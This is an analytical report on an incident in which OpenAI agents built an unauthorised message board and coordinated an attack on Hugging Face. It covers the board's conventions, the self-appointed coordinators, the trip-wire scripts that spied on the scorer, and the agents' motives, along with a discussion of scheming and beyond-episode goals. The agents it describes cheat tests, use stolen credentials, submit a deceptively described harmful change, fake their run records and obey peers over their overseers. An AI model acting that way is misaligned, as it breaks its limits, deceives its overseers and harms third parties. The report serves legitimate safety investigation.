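| Information and ideas | 37,386 | 50% |
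| Questions and requests | 19,261 | 26% |
| Results | 6,716 | 9% |
| Files | 5,161 | 7% |
| Coordination, such as claims and holds | 3,810 | 5% |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 | 4% |

These add up to about 75,400 messages and files, an average of 63 per participant and ten per minute. The method left another 75,169 entries unsorted, most of them probably pieces of files. Agents had to split each file over many entries, so files took up far more of the board than the table suggests. In the same week, pieces of identified files made up 87% of all entries.

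A newcomer therefore needed a way to find messages among many fragments. Nearly all the agents' entries began with "zz". The usual tool for reading the server listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put the agents' messages at the top. Wijk and colleagues think this is why the agents adopted it, although PHASEONE10841 may also have copied it from an entry it had seen called "zzhacked".

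### Names, replies and mailboxes

After the prefix, an agent usually put the type of message, such as ASK, ANSWER, IDEA, OFFER or URG (urgent). Many messages also included the sender's name, the recipient's name and the time, so a note posted at 21:13 contained "OS2113". A question often ended with the tag that a reply should carry, such as "zzANSWER" followed by the sender's name, so the sender could look for that tag instead of reading the whole board.

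Agents commonly based their names on their task numbers. When several had the same task, they added letters, as in 23619B, 23619E and 23619F. Wijk and colleagues at first doubted whether each name belonged to a single agent. Once they could trace messages to transcripts, they found that most names did, with occasional cases of mistaken identity.

The messages were so compressed that an outsider could hardly follow them, but new agents often understood them at once. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents already shared much of the context because they ran the same or similar models on similar tasks. Ought's volunteers lacked this shared context and sometimes spent a whole turn reading a predecessor's notes.

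By the morning of 9 July, agents were sending each other files. The sender cut a file into numbered pieces and posted each one as an entry, and the receiver reassembled them, often with a script. A file took about 190 entries on average. Wijk and colleagues found 5,855 files in their copy of the board, which also included some later activity. They could decode 77% of the files, and the rest were incomplete or damaged.

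As the board filled up, even listing its messages became slow. By the evening of 9 July, the list had reached 14 megabytes. That evening, one agent created a separate mailbox for messages addressed to it and announced this on the board, but nobody ever used the mailbox.

About five hours later, 23619E had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. It asked other agents to put their replies in its inbox and tried to answer 23619B the same way, but 23619B had no inbox. About five hours after that, 23619B posted a message in 23619E's inbox and started using the new method. Later, an agent found a third inbox seven minutes after its creation and copied the design. That agent's inbox eventually held 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent over 19,000 messages through mailboxes.

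That mailboxes were invented twice independently is consistent with Anthropic's observation that 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a branch. Thinking alike helped the agents on the board, because one that had already considered mailboxes would quickly see what another agent's mailbox was for. But the first mailbox failed, so even an idea that comes easily to every agent needs some agents to start using it.

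### Owners, holds and vetoes

Agents also needed rules for shared resources. They named an "owner" for a file or a line of work, and only the owner was supposed to change it. An agent could post HOLD to ask others to wait, GO to approve an action, STOP to end one, or VETO to forbid a proposal. These rules served the same purpose as the locks in an earlier section, but the store didn't enforce them, so an agent could ignore a HOLD and write anyway.

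In one case the rules worked well. A team had prepared a file for its attempt to cheat the test and put it in a shared location. Agent B was the owner. The file disappeared and B did not respond. Agent D had a copy, but weighed whether breaking the single-writer rule was "worse than missing". It then proceeded as follows:

1. It tested its own copy of the file.
2. It looked for a precedent and found that agent C had once waited a certain time before replacing a file in an emergency.
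3. It announced a countdown on the board, so that any team member could object.
4. Nobody did, and it put its copy in place.
5. B came back, thanked D for taking over, and stopped writing to the file itself.

The countdown worked like an improvised lease, but the store would not have rejected a late write from B, so the solution depended on B reading what D had posted and giving up its claim.

Another agent used the same procedure for a proposal with higher stakes, saying it would proceed unless somebody vetoed it. It allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto, which was too short to offer any protection. Nobody replied in time, and the agent went ahead.

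Forty seconds is short even for a group this large. Suppose ten agents knew enough to judge the proposal, and each checked the board once every ten minutes at an unpredictable time. The chance that none of them would see it within 40 seconds is (1 − 40/600)^10, or about 50%. Any who did see it would still need time to think and reply. A ten-minute window would have given all ten a chance to read the proposal, though any who checked near the end would have had little time to answer.

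Agents broke other rules too. One found that somebody had changed a shared repository despite its HOLD, so its planned job would now run the wrong code. Another noted that many agents were violating a hold, but it still complied. Agents could also read the rules as permitting whatever they did not forbid. One that had found login details for a cloud service noted that the board had no hold against using them outside Hugging Face, and concluded that it was free to look at what they gave access to.

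Wijk and colleagues found that agents followed these rules sensibly in many cases. They give examples but don't report how often agents kept holds or respected vetoes.

### Signing messages

Anyone could post under any name. Early on 13 July, an agent admitted that it had mixed up two names and posted as another agent, which set off an action nobody wanted. One agent had also worried that someone might impersonate others on purpose.

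An agent called CDA23 then announced that a GO order would need a digital signature. To sign messages, an agent uses two keys, one that it publishes under its name and one that it keeps secret. It computes a signature from the text of each message with the secret key, and anyone can use the published key to check that the signature matches the message. The check fails if the text changes or if somebody without the secret key writes the message.

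Nineteen agents published keys within about two and a quarter hours and sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day. A later group rediscovered the board after 13 July, evidently learned the method from what the first group had left there, and sent many more messages.

A signature can prove that the same agent wrote two messages, but not that the agent was the first to use its name or that its messages are true. The agents had no trusted list of names and keys, and one of them appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Signatures therefore gave the board a reliable record of who wrote an entry, but not of the grounds for it, which provenance also requires.

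### A coordinator that nobody appointed

The second agent with PHASEONE10841's task had a much larger budget left and took over its predecessor's notes. It also used the name PHASEONE, with a suffix that OpenAI removed from the published report. It saw "too many duplicate efforts" on the board and began assigning work, mostly on ways to make a cheated result look legitimate.

This agent sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active. Its share fell from closer to 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were organising the attack on Hugging Face. These figures are rough because Wijk and colleagues had to combine two ways of recognising an assignment.

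Agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of them on, so its influence extended beyond its own messages. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine (30%) had received work that could be traced back to it. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 48%.

This agent became a coordinator by posting assignments on the board that other agents chose to accept. It had no authority from an operator, unlike Cursor's planners and the chief executive in Anthropic's game swarms. It had a large budget, detailed notes and an early start, and agents with impossible tasks had little else to do. Wijk and colleagues did not test which of these factors mattered.

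During the attack, other coordinators appeared, including agents called JAN183411 and LILY, and divided the work into "lanes". The first PHASEONE coordinator played only a minor part in the attack. So the group did not depend on one leader throughout, even if it later lost all its leading attackers at once.

### Could a single agent have done as much?

Cotra and her co-authors conclude that the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Agents built modified versions of many of the test's target programs, learned part of how the real scoring worked, and made tools that others could use immediately. Some of this required experiments whose results appeared on the board only after the agent that ran them had stopped, so no single agent could have both run the experiment and used the result.

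The board helped the agents investigate why their containers sometimes restarted without warning. Each agent could observe only its own container, so they compared cases on the board. They first blamed a shortage of memory, then dropped this idea when others reported restarts while using little memory. One agent claimed that the restarts came at regular intervals and predicted the next wave, but others quickly proved it wrong.

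The agents did not always correct each other in time, though. A second agent, also sure it had found a regular interval, persuaded others to bring their plans forward, but the next wave came much later than it had expected.

Wijk and colleagues are cautious about what the milestones show, since they didn't measure how hard each one was. They also find it difficult to say how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents' main goal was to find a general way past the scorer. They never found one during the period studied, and they probably didn't need one.

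OpenAI, by contrast, writes in a discussion of Hugging Face's security that the group "successfully completed its objectives". The agents did gain extensive access to Hugging Face, but they wanted it mainly to pass the test, and it did not give them the method they were looking for.

Nobody compared the group with the same number of agents working alone. With tens of thousands of runs, some agent might have broken into Hugging Face without help. In the team-size experiments in the previous section, ten separate teams of ten did better than one team of 100. Agents split across several boards might have been less likely to all settle on the same mistaken idea about the scorer, although agents of the same model could have made that mistake independently. The strongest evidence that working as a group helped comes from cases where agents combined observations or used each other's tools, and the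 weakest is the number of agents involved.

### How much could the investigators check?

The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices. They started with about 80 selected transcripts, and OpenAI soon added about 200. When they later traced a sample of messages to their authors, they realised that these transcripts covered only a minority of the activity in the attack. OpenAI checked and estimated the share at roughly 30%. It invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and on the last visit provided about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board.

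They then took 100 random messages and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They found the exact action for 93, a likely author for six more, and neither for the last one. They conclude that their transcripts include the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. That is plausible, though a sample of 100 is too small to distinguish 99% from 96% with much confidence. Parts of many transcripts are missing, so the set contains a little over 90% of the activity itself.

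No one could read all of this in six days, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The investigators left most of the analysis to instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 worth of computing and wrote well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked samples but often had to rely on conclusions they couldn't verify. One instance overlooked a large part of the data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

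Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a harmful change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The instance that summarised the transcript did not make clear that this description was deceptive. A second instance judged the summary, if anything, too critical, because other agents on the board had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their analysts lied deliberately, but say they might have missed it.

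Some agents also tried to alter the records of their own runs. The investigators found only small, obvious faked passages, but they might have missed more convincing ones.

These weaknesses affect some findings more than others. The number of messages comes from a copy of the board, so anyone with that copy could repeat the count. The figure of about 700 attackers relies on Sol's classification of transcripts. Accounts of why an agent did something, or of how impressive a joint project was, depend most on Sol's judgement and are the least certain.

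### The dispute over independence

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the investigators. It could also remove any non-public information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July, which is close to what the investigation covered in practice, since the investigators saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt. The scope excluded the training runs in which agents had first learned to use boards and OpenAI's response to the warnings in June.

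A month earlier, METR had described the access that outside investigators should have after a serious incident. Compared with that proposal, as The Decoder reports it, the investigators received only part of what they needed:

| Access that METR had proposed | Access in this case |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Only GPT-5.6 Sol, not the internal model behind most of the attack |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, many with small gaps |
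| Interview staff | Nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the scope |

The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did, but couldn't test whether the internal model would do it again in other circumstances or find out how it came to behave that way. OpenAI's report discusses training, but the investigators did not see it before publication, and checking it was not part of their task.

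Wijk and colleagues accepted no payment, though the computing was free. Their private report quoted more than 100 original passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, so they had to paraphrase others. OpenAI also removed some figures and details about how the internal model had been trained and used. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, the cuts did not affect anything important to their conclusions.

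They also disclose that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their findings but write that these concerns influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction, and a reader can't tell which ones.

To its credit, OpenAI let the investigators return when their data proved inadequate, and it raised their computing limits tenfold. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have had transcripts for less than a third of the relevant activity. Cotra and her co-authors call the arrangement an excellent precedent. It was better than an account by OpenAI alone, since the investigators could contradict the company on points such as the agents' motives. But an investigation is not fully independent if the company sets the scope and can remove passages.

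The agreement also excluded whether the July events were part of a wider pattern. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised boards of various kinds since at least May. Wijk and colleagues add in a footnote that improvised boards have appeared in incidents involving other companies' agents. They don't say how many incidents there were or how many runs passed without one, so the footnote is evidence that the behaviour is not unique to OpenAI's models, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

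## Does a long collective project give any single instance a long planning horizon?

The July agents kept shared projects going for days, and some of those projects outlasted the agents that started them. It doesn't follow that any one agent was looking days ahead. "Long horizon" can refer to three different lengths of time:

- *Project length* is the time from the first work on a project to the last.
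- *Planning horizon* is how far ahead the outcomes lie that an agent is trying to bring about with its present actions.
- *Horizon of concern* is how late an outcome can come and still matter to the agent.

Suppose an instance in the two-week compiler project picks a failing test, spends two hours getting it to pass, pushes the fix and stops. It plans only two hours ahead and may have no preference about what happens after the test passes. The next instance picks from the tests that still fail. A project could continue like this for a year without any instance planning more than a few hours ahead.

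How far ahead an agent plans can also differ from how far ahead it cares. A gardener paid by the day may space young oaks for the size they will reach in a century, because the employer wants it, while caring only about the day's wages. An instance told to write code that people can still maintain next year may be in the same position. Conversely, an agent might care about the distant future but plan only an hour ahead because it can't predict anything later. The horizon of concern matters most for safety, because an agent that cares about the distant future may make long plans that nobody asked for.

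None of these is the *task horizon* that METR estimates for AI models, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks one agent can finish. An agent might do four hours of human work in 20 minutes, and its task horizon would be the same whether or not the agent cared what happened afterwards. The estimate also describes one agent at a time, so it doesn't show what 2,000 successive runs can do with a shared repository.

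### Why short runs might be safe

There is a simple argument that short runs limit the danger from AI agents:

1. Training on short episodes produces an agent that cares only about outcomes within an episode.
2. An agent that cares only about those outcomes has no reason to gather resources for later.
3. Therefore, short-lived agents do not accumulate power.

An episode is, roughly, a stretch of activity that training scores as one unit.

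Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes a related case for bounded tasks. It pictures highly capable AI as a large collection of services, whereas earlier studies had usually pictured a single rational agent pursuing a goal. In a 2018 EA Global talk of the same name, Drexler described such systems as doing what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". A wiki entry, *AI Services (CAIS)*, gives the example of a superb translator, which would need to know a great deal about engineering, history and science, but whose job would still end once the text was translated. The entry also counts agents trained in episodes as services.

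Drexler argues that not all goals give an agent reason to seek money, computing power and its own survival. For example, a translator whose only goal is to translate today's page has no use for money next year. He also argues that systems with bounded goals could together provide every kind of service. This is partly a reply to the idea that almost any goal gives an agent reason to seek these things, since they help with almost anything.

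Drexler's model is partly a description of how AI develops and partly advice on how to build it. In a later reassessment, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that it fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently from what he expected. In the 2019 report, he called for further study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a system of services, and he did not treat bounded services as automatically safe. A store that carries work from one service to the next is an obvious place to look for such behaviour.

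### Does training on short episodes make an agent short-sighted?

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether a model might behave well in training as a way to gain power later. Such a model would need a *beyond-episode goal*, which is a goal about what its actions lead to after the episode ends.

Whether a goal counts as beyond-episode depends on where the episode ends. A developer may call each run an episode because it has a clear start and finish. Carlsmith calls this the "intuitive episode". The "incentivized episode", the period over which training pushes the model to improve results, can be longer. Carlsmith cites work by Krueger and colleagues in which very simple agents learned to optimise across episodes under a training method meant to make them short-sighted.

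A shared store could blur the boundary between training runs. Suppose an agent leaves a note there during one run, and an agent in another run reads it and scores higher. Training would normally credit that score to the reader's actions and not directly reward the writer. But agents that read a shared store often write to it too, and rewarding a successful run strengthens much of what the agent did in it, which can include writing notes. OpenAI found that training had reinforced its models' use of unofficial channels. That finding doesn't show whether the models learned to value what happens after a run, because an agent can also benefit from a shared store during its own run.

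Even if nothing passes between episodes, training on short episodes may not produce short-sighted goals. Carlsmith points out that goals may have no time limit by default. A model trained to fix programs may acquire the goal that the program works, not that it works only until the run ends. Time within a run may also differ from calendar time, for instance if a harness pauses the run for a week and then resumes it.

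Training penalises a beyond-episode goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward now for a later benefit. Developers can also search for situations in which the model would make this trade and train it not to. But both methods work only where the goal conflicts with earning reward in the current episode. If every training run starts with an empty store and leaves nothing behind, a goal such as having the program work next week may never affect the score. The same model could act on that goal once an operator connects it to a persistent store.

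Training might also produce a long-term goal, because a model whose goal is to have influence later has a reason to score well now. But training changes the weights in small steps, and each step towards such a goal would have to improve the score. Carlsmith considers this a serious objection but doesn't think it rules out the possibility.

Carlsmith expects beyond-episode goals, which concern outcomes after a training episode ends, to be more likely in models trained on long tasks, such as making money for a company over a year. Useful research on AI safety may not need such training. Carlsmith finds the arguments about beyond-episode goals inconclusive overall. The study is theoretical, and its conclusions assume that models make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Still, it gives good reason to doubt that an agent's goals must be limited to the time span of its training episodes.

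### How a short-sighted agent can provide for later

Suppose that training really did produce an agent that cares only about its own run. It could still gather resources for later. Imagine that the agent can do something useful to later instances, such as writing careful notes or saving a password, at a cost c to its own work. It will do so if

r + w × p × b > c

Here r is what the agent gains during its own run, b is the benefit to later instances, p is the chance that one of them finds and uses what the agent left, and w is how much the agent cares about that benefit. A short-sighted agent has w = 0, but it will still leave something for later instances if r is greater than c.

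One way a store can raise r is by supplying a later goal, for example through a queue entry that reads "prepare next week's release". The agent gets credit for the entry today, so next week's needs become part of its present task. Even a short-sighted agent would reserve computing power for next month if an entry told it to.

The store may also name a successor. If the harness rejects any run that ends without notes for the next instance, r includes the whole value of the run. Naming the reader also raises p, which matters if the agent cares about later outcomes. In Carlsmith's example, GPT-6 is too weak to gain power itself, but GPT-8 will be strong enough. GPT-6 would have to influence the values of GPT-7, which would then influence GPT-8, and human monitoring might stop it at either step. GPT-6 might be more willing to help if it expected GPT-8 to repay it or to have similar values anyway.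 Instances with the same weights avoid much of this difficulty, because a note can reach the successor directly and the successor probably has similar values, though different instructions could still give it a different aim.

Finally, an agent that helps others through a shared store can benefit while it is still running. If it answers a question on a busy board, it may get an answer to its own question an hour later. The answer it posted stays on the board for others to use, whether or not it cared about them.

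Another weakness in the conclusion that short-lived agents do not accumulate power is that power can accumulate in the store they share. Suppose each run adds one working tool, and 1% of the existing tools stop working between runs. After 100 runs the store holds about 63 working tools, and over time the number approaches 1/0.01, or 100, even though no instance made more than one of them. If half the tools stopped working between runs, the store would never hold more than two working tools.

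Drexler argues that a system of many agents is not equivalent to a single agent and need not pursue one goal. He accepts that such a system can seek resources, either as a "tropism", like a plant's growth towards light, or because someone asked for it, but he denies that this gives the system a will. This is a good reason not to treat everything in a store as one agent's plan, but it is less reassuring about the risk, because a list of working passwords is dangerous whatever the reasons for collecting it. The agents that regained administrator access on 19 July could have used the earlier group's material even if nobody had left it for them.

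### A newcomer with a larger budget

On the July message board, agents did help others that would outlast them. At about 08:30 on 9 July, the second PHASEONE agent mentioned its large budget, asked PHASEONE10841 for its full notes, and promised to give credit and collaborate. Wijk and colleagues report that PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the newcomer "can take over research" and posted its notes as an encoded file, split into several pieces.

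The notes showed that the newcomer's predecessor had already inspected one piece of source code, so the newcomer decided not to check it again. They also described an investigation under way on a rented server outside OpenAI. A separate message repeated the belief shared on the board that the scorer would check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the handoff apparently passed on a mistake along with the useful findings.

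PHASEONE10841 clearly took into account that the newcomer could continue for longer. This is evidence that it planned beyond its own budget, but weaker evidence that it cared about what happened after its run ended. Both agents had the same task, and PHASEONE10841 was still running that afternoon, when it tested a technique another agent had posted. It could have hoped to benefit from the newcomer's work while it was still running.

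The same agent, PHASEONE10841, also started something that went well beyond any plan it is known to have made. At about 08:00 that morning, it found a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that might help and asked on the board whether anyone had login details. Nearly 26 hours later, another agent took up the search and found some login details. The main attack began the following day. The request had stayed on the board, and other agents built on the answer. The project became longer because each agent added a step, even if no agent had foreseen the whole sequence.

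### Notes that survived a reset

The unexplained container restarts could return an agent's memory to an earlier state without removing its posts from the board. Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 random messages, and two came from periods that the agent who wrote them later forgot because of a reset. The same agent wrote both, and its reasoning showed that it had seen messages it did not remember sending.

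That agent was in much the same position as a new instance reading a predecessor's notes, except that it had written the notes itself. The investigators estimate that resets erased about 3–4% of agents' activity after they found the board, which would average roughly 45 minutes to an hour in a 24-hour run.

Agents seem to have responded by periodically backing up their notes on the board. One, called NEWSIG, also set up a program that posted regular signals, so that other agents could tell when a reset had happened by when the signals stopped, even if NEWSIG forgot everything it had been doing. The signals stopped early on 12 July. The investigators think the signals revealed a minor detail of how resets worked, but did not confirm this.

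These backups show that a store can preserve a plan when its author forgets it. They are only weak evidence of concern for the distant future, because an agent that cares only about its own task also has reason to protect its notes from a reset an hour away.

### Results that came too late for the experimenter

Some experiments could help only other agents. The agents wanted to know how the scorer worked, but it ran only after an agent submitted its answer, and by then the agent had stopped. An agent called 49903 proposed a way round this, which the investigators call a "trip-wire":

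1. An agent starts a background script that watches the file containing its flag.
2. The agent submits its answer, and its run ends.
3. The scorer opens the file in the agent's container to check the answer.
4. The script notices this and posts details of the scorer's process on the board.
5. Other agents read the message and use it to design the next trip-wire.

The agent that set the trip-wire would never see the result. It also risked its own score, because a faulty script could interrupt the scorer. Wijk and colleagues paraphrase one agent as reasoning that it would not see the evidence after it exited, but that leaving the script would be altruistic.

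The first attempts, on 9 July, caused several false alarms because agents set off their own scripts by opening the file. A few trip-wires then worked but showed little more than that something had read the file. The second PHASEONE agent later revived the project and told others to recruit agents near the end of their budgets. Many attempts failed on 10 July. Early on 11 July, recruiters found an agent called URI23816B, and several others helped it with its script. After it submitted its answer, the script posted the beginning of the exact command that ran the scorer. Later agents used this to target their own trip-wires more precisely.

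It is unclear how often trip-wires worked. A search for such messages found 351, but the investigators expect most to be false positives, because a message triggered by the scorer's visit can look the same as one the agent triggered by accident. Still, the successful cases are the clearest evidence that agents acted for outcomes beyond their own runs. In the formula above, r was close to zero for these agents unless they gained something from the act of cooperating, and c could include failing their task.

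The planning horizon was still fairly short. The scorer visited soon after submission, and other agents could use the result within hours or days. An agent can set a trip-wire without considering what will happen next month.

### Whose goal was it?

Most agents in the incident were still trying to pass their own tasks. The investigators had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and nearly all showed interest in the scorer, which determined whether each agent passed. A discovery that helped everyone would also help the agent that made it, if it came in time.

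49903, which invented the trip-wire, also put its own task first when it conflicted with the collective project. As it prepared to submit, it had a more ambitious script ready that could have tested a way of tampering with the scorer. It was over 90% confident that it already had the correct flag, so it estimated that the script could help in less than 5% of cases and had perhaps a more than 20% chance of making it fail. It deleted the script minutes before submitting. Some agents that did go ahead believed they had already lost, because they had seen their flag in a forbidden way. They had almost nothing to lose by helping, so even slight concern for others could have been enough to motivate them.

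The agents may have acted without any such concern. Wijk and colleagues note that agents may have taken requests on the board as instructions, which would fit their training to collaborate. On this reading, an agent set a trip-wire because it was asked to. The agent's written reasoning about altruism is some evidence against this, but a model trained to cooperate may also learn to describe its actions as altruistic.

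July was also an imperfect test of what short training episodes do. OpenAI removed details of the internal model's training from the published report, so readers can't tell whether these agents were trained on short episodes.

Starting new instances with an empty store would show whether a goal came from instructions or was the agent's own. The new instances would lack a goal that came from stored messages, but they could bring back one that training had put in the weights. OpenAI unintentionally ran part of this test when it rebuilt its server. Agents soon set up new boards, so the habit of communicating did not depend on the old messages. But the first message on the main board asked for help with the sender's own task, and an agent with no interest in later outcomes might have written the same thing.

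## Why do instances help each other, and when do they fight?

The July agents spent much of their time on one another's problems, although each had its own task and OpenAI had meant them to work alone. Several explanations could account for this, and each implies a different change that should make the help stop:

| Explanation | Why an instance would help | What should stop the help |
|---|---|---|
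| Shared immediate interest | The result is also useful for its own task | Making the result useless for its own task |
| Reciprocity | It expects something in return | Ruling out any later contact |
| Peers' messages as instructions | Another agent told it to | Removing the request but leaving the need visible |
| Concern for peers | It wants other agents to succeed | Making the help useless to them but leaving the request in place |
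| Reasoning from similarity | It expects its copies to choose as it does | Replacing the copies with agents that choose independently |
| Training to collaborate | Training rewarded collaboration | Training a similar model without such rewards |

Training could also work through any of the other five. For example, a model trained in groups might learn to care about its peers, or just to do what they ask. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that it had deactivated the internal model and restricted researchers' access to it, so the evidence comes from the model's transcripts and from experiments with other models.

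### Training agents to work together

In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicted that AI companies would soon train instances to coordinate. At the time, developers mostly relied on prompts that fixed each instance's role. In Anthropic's research system, the prompt even specified how many subagents the lead agent should start. Epoch AI compared such prompts to "let's think step by step", a phrase people added to their questions until training made it unnecessary. Training could also teach instances not to interfere with each other when they edit the same files.

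OpenAI's account of its own training fits the prediction. Its models learned to collaborate through an official tool and sometimes improvised other channels. OpenAI adds that such a channel could begin without any intent to cooperate, for example when one agent left itself a reminder and another found it and used the same place to make contact.

This helps explain why the July agents started using a message board so quickly, but not why some of them gave up their own chance of passing. Training on rewards should discourage an agent from lowering its own score. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* hypothesizes that cooperative multi-agent training can favour such sacrifices when the group gains more than the individual loses.

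Suppose ten agents train together, and one can run an experiment that lowers its own chance of passing by 50 percentage points but raises each other agent's by 10. The group gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 expected passes. If training scores each agent separately, the experimenter's expected score falls by 0.5, so training discourages the experiment. If every agent receives the group's average score, the experimenter's expected score rises by 0.04, so training reinforces the experiment.

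OpenAI says collaboration was beneficial in its multi-agent training, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But those agents were working on parts of the same task, while most agents on the July board had different tasks. So the habit of collaborating would have had to carry over to a setting where it no longer earned a reward. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one on individual scores and one on group scores, and compare how often each gives up its own reward to help an unrelated agent.

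### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

*Liquid intelligence* discusses the idea that agents have a strong incentive to cooperate if they are copies of one another. Suppose two copies, A and B, can each help the other. Helping costs the helper 1 point and gives the other copy 3. They choose separately, without seeing each other's choice:

| | B helps | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **A helps** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
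| **A refuses** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each copy scores one point more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both score higher if both help than if both refuse.

A might reason that B has the same weights and faces the same problem, so B will probably make the same choice. If the match is certain, only two outcomes are possible, 2 points each or nothing each, so A should help. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning *superrationality*. It can also work when the match is imperfect. If q is the chance that B chooses as A does, A's expected scores are:

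- Help: 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1
- Refuse: 3(1 − q)

Helping has the higher expected score if q is more than two thirds.

The standard objection is that A's choice has no effect on B's. Suppose B helps with probability p, whatever A does. A then expects 3p − 1 points from helping and 3p from refusing, so refusing is always one point better. Under *causal decision theory*, which judges an action only by what it causes, A should therefore refuse. A's decision to help doesn't cause B to help, even if it is good evidence that B will.

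Defenders of superrationality reply that two copies that reason superrationally get 2 points each, while two causal reasoners get nothing. Causal theorists answer that each of the successful copies could have got 3 by refusing. This dispute is about what a rational agent should do, but predicting what AI agents will do requires knowing how they actually reason, which training can change. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports that the language model Kimi K2.6 became more sympathetic to causal decision theory, even in abstract discussion, after training on dilemmas of this kind.

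One possible reason is how such training assigns credit. If it scores each copy separately, a copy that happens to refuse to help scores one point more against the same opponent than a copy that helps, so training favours refusing. Instances with identical weights could therefore become less cooperative towards each other as they train.

### Why 100 agents joined the attack

The 100 agents whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify joined the attack around 08:00 to 09:00 UTC on 11 July. An agent could have several reasons:

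| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its source code or direct access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever opportunities appeared | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it was supposed to attack | 25 |
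| Helping peers, strengthening the group or reciprocity | 21 |

These add up to 367, an average of nearly four reasons per agent. The AI also picked a main reason for each agent. For about 60% of agents, it was understanding the scorer, and for about 30%, it was finding solutions or other agents' records. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications in detail, and they think these two motives were often hard to distinguish.

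The results suggest that agents joined mainly out of shared interest, though an agent could have more than one motive. JAN183411, which became a coordinator of the attack, hoped to find records of attempts at its own task, but also noted that it had a large budget and could "help broader ecosystem".

Only a quarter of the agents had an assignment or a place in a division of labour, so obedience to direct orders can't explain most of the joining. But agents sometimes treated a peer's message as permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped before running code on Hugging Face's systems because it recognised that its instructions did not cover this. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and went ahead, although the sender had no more authority than it did. OpenAI is now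 building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. If agents trained this way ignored orders from peers but still answered open requests for help, obedience would not be the whole explanation.

The classification can't separate concern for peers from reciprocity, because both fall in one category. Explicit trades were rare. In one, two agents each monitored a modified program the other had stored, ready to restore it if it disappeared. The arrangement was meant to survive a crash by either agent.

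None of the categories concerns being a copy, so the table doesn't directly support the explanation that agents reasoned from their similarity. About 5% of the attackers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a different model from the rest. This is weak evidence against the explanation, since agents may not have known which model their peers ran, or may have thought the two models similar enough for the same reasoning to apply.

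### Agents that risked their own tasks

Shared interest explains less well why an agent would help the group when doing so could ruin its own chances. Some of the board's projects depended on experiments that carried this risk. Agents had built easier versions of the programs they were supposed to attack, and hoped the test would load one of these instead of the original. To find out whether it would, an agent had to bring down its own target program. If no replacement appeared, the agent couldn't recover the original and would almost certainly fail its task.

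Others tried to force their containers to restart. Agent 62370 urged agent 53927 to try this after making a backup. Agent 53927 agreed and promised to report what happened, but it never did, and its transcript ends just after its attempt. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that the crash was permanent and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

Another experiment forced too much text into the output of an agent's tools. On the evening of 9 July, after all the volunteers had fallen silent, an agent told others to stop. Seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before this warning, the most in any five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours. The next highest was four. The investigators did not confirm that the experiment caused the crashes.

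Several volunteers believed they were "poisoned", the board's term for agents that had seen their flag in a forbidden way and therefore expected the scorer to reject it. This belief made them think they had little to lose by volunteering. Suppose an experiment would raise the chance of passing by 0.1 percentage points for each of 300 other agents, adding 0.3 expected passes in total. An agent with a 2% chance of passing would give up 0.02 expected passes, so it would volunteer if it valued a peer's pass at least one-fifteenth as much as its own. An agent with a 60% chance would have to value a peer's pass at least twice as much as its own.

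The volunteers could therefore have acted as they did even if they cared only slightly about others. However, they probably underestimated what they were risking. OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so a poisoned agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already knew.

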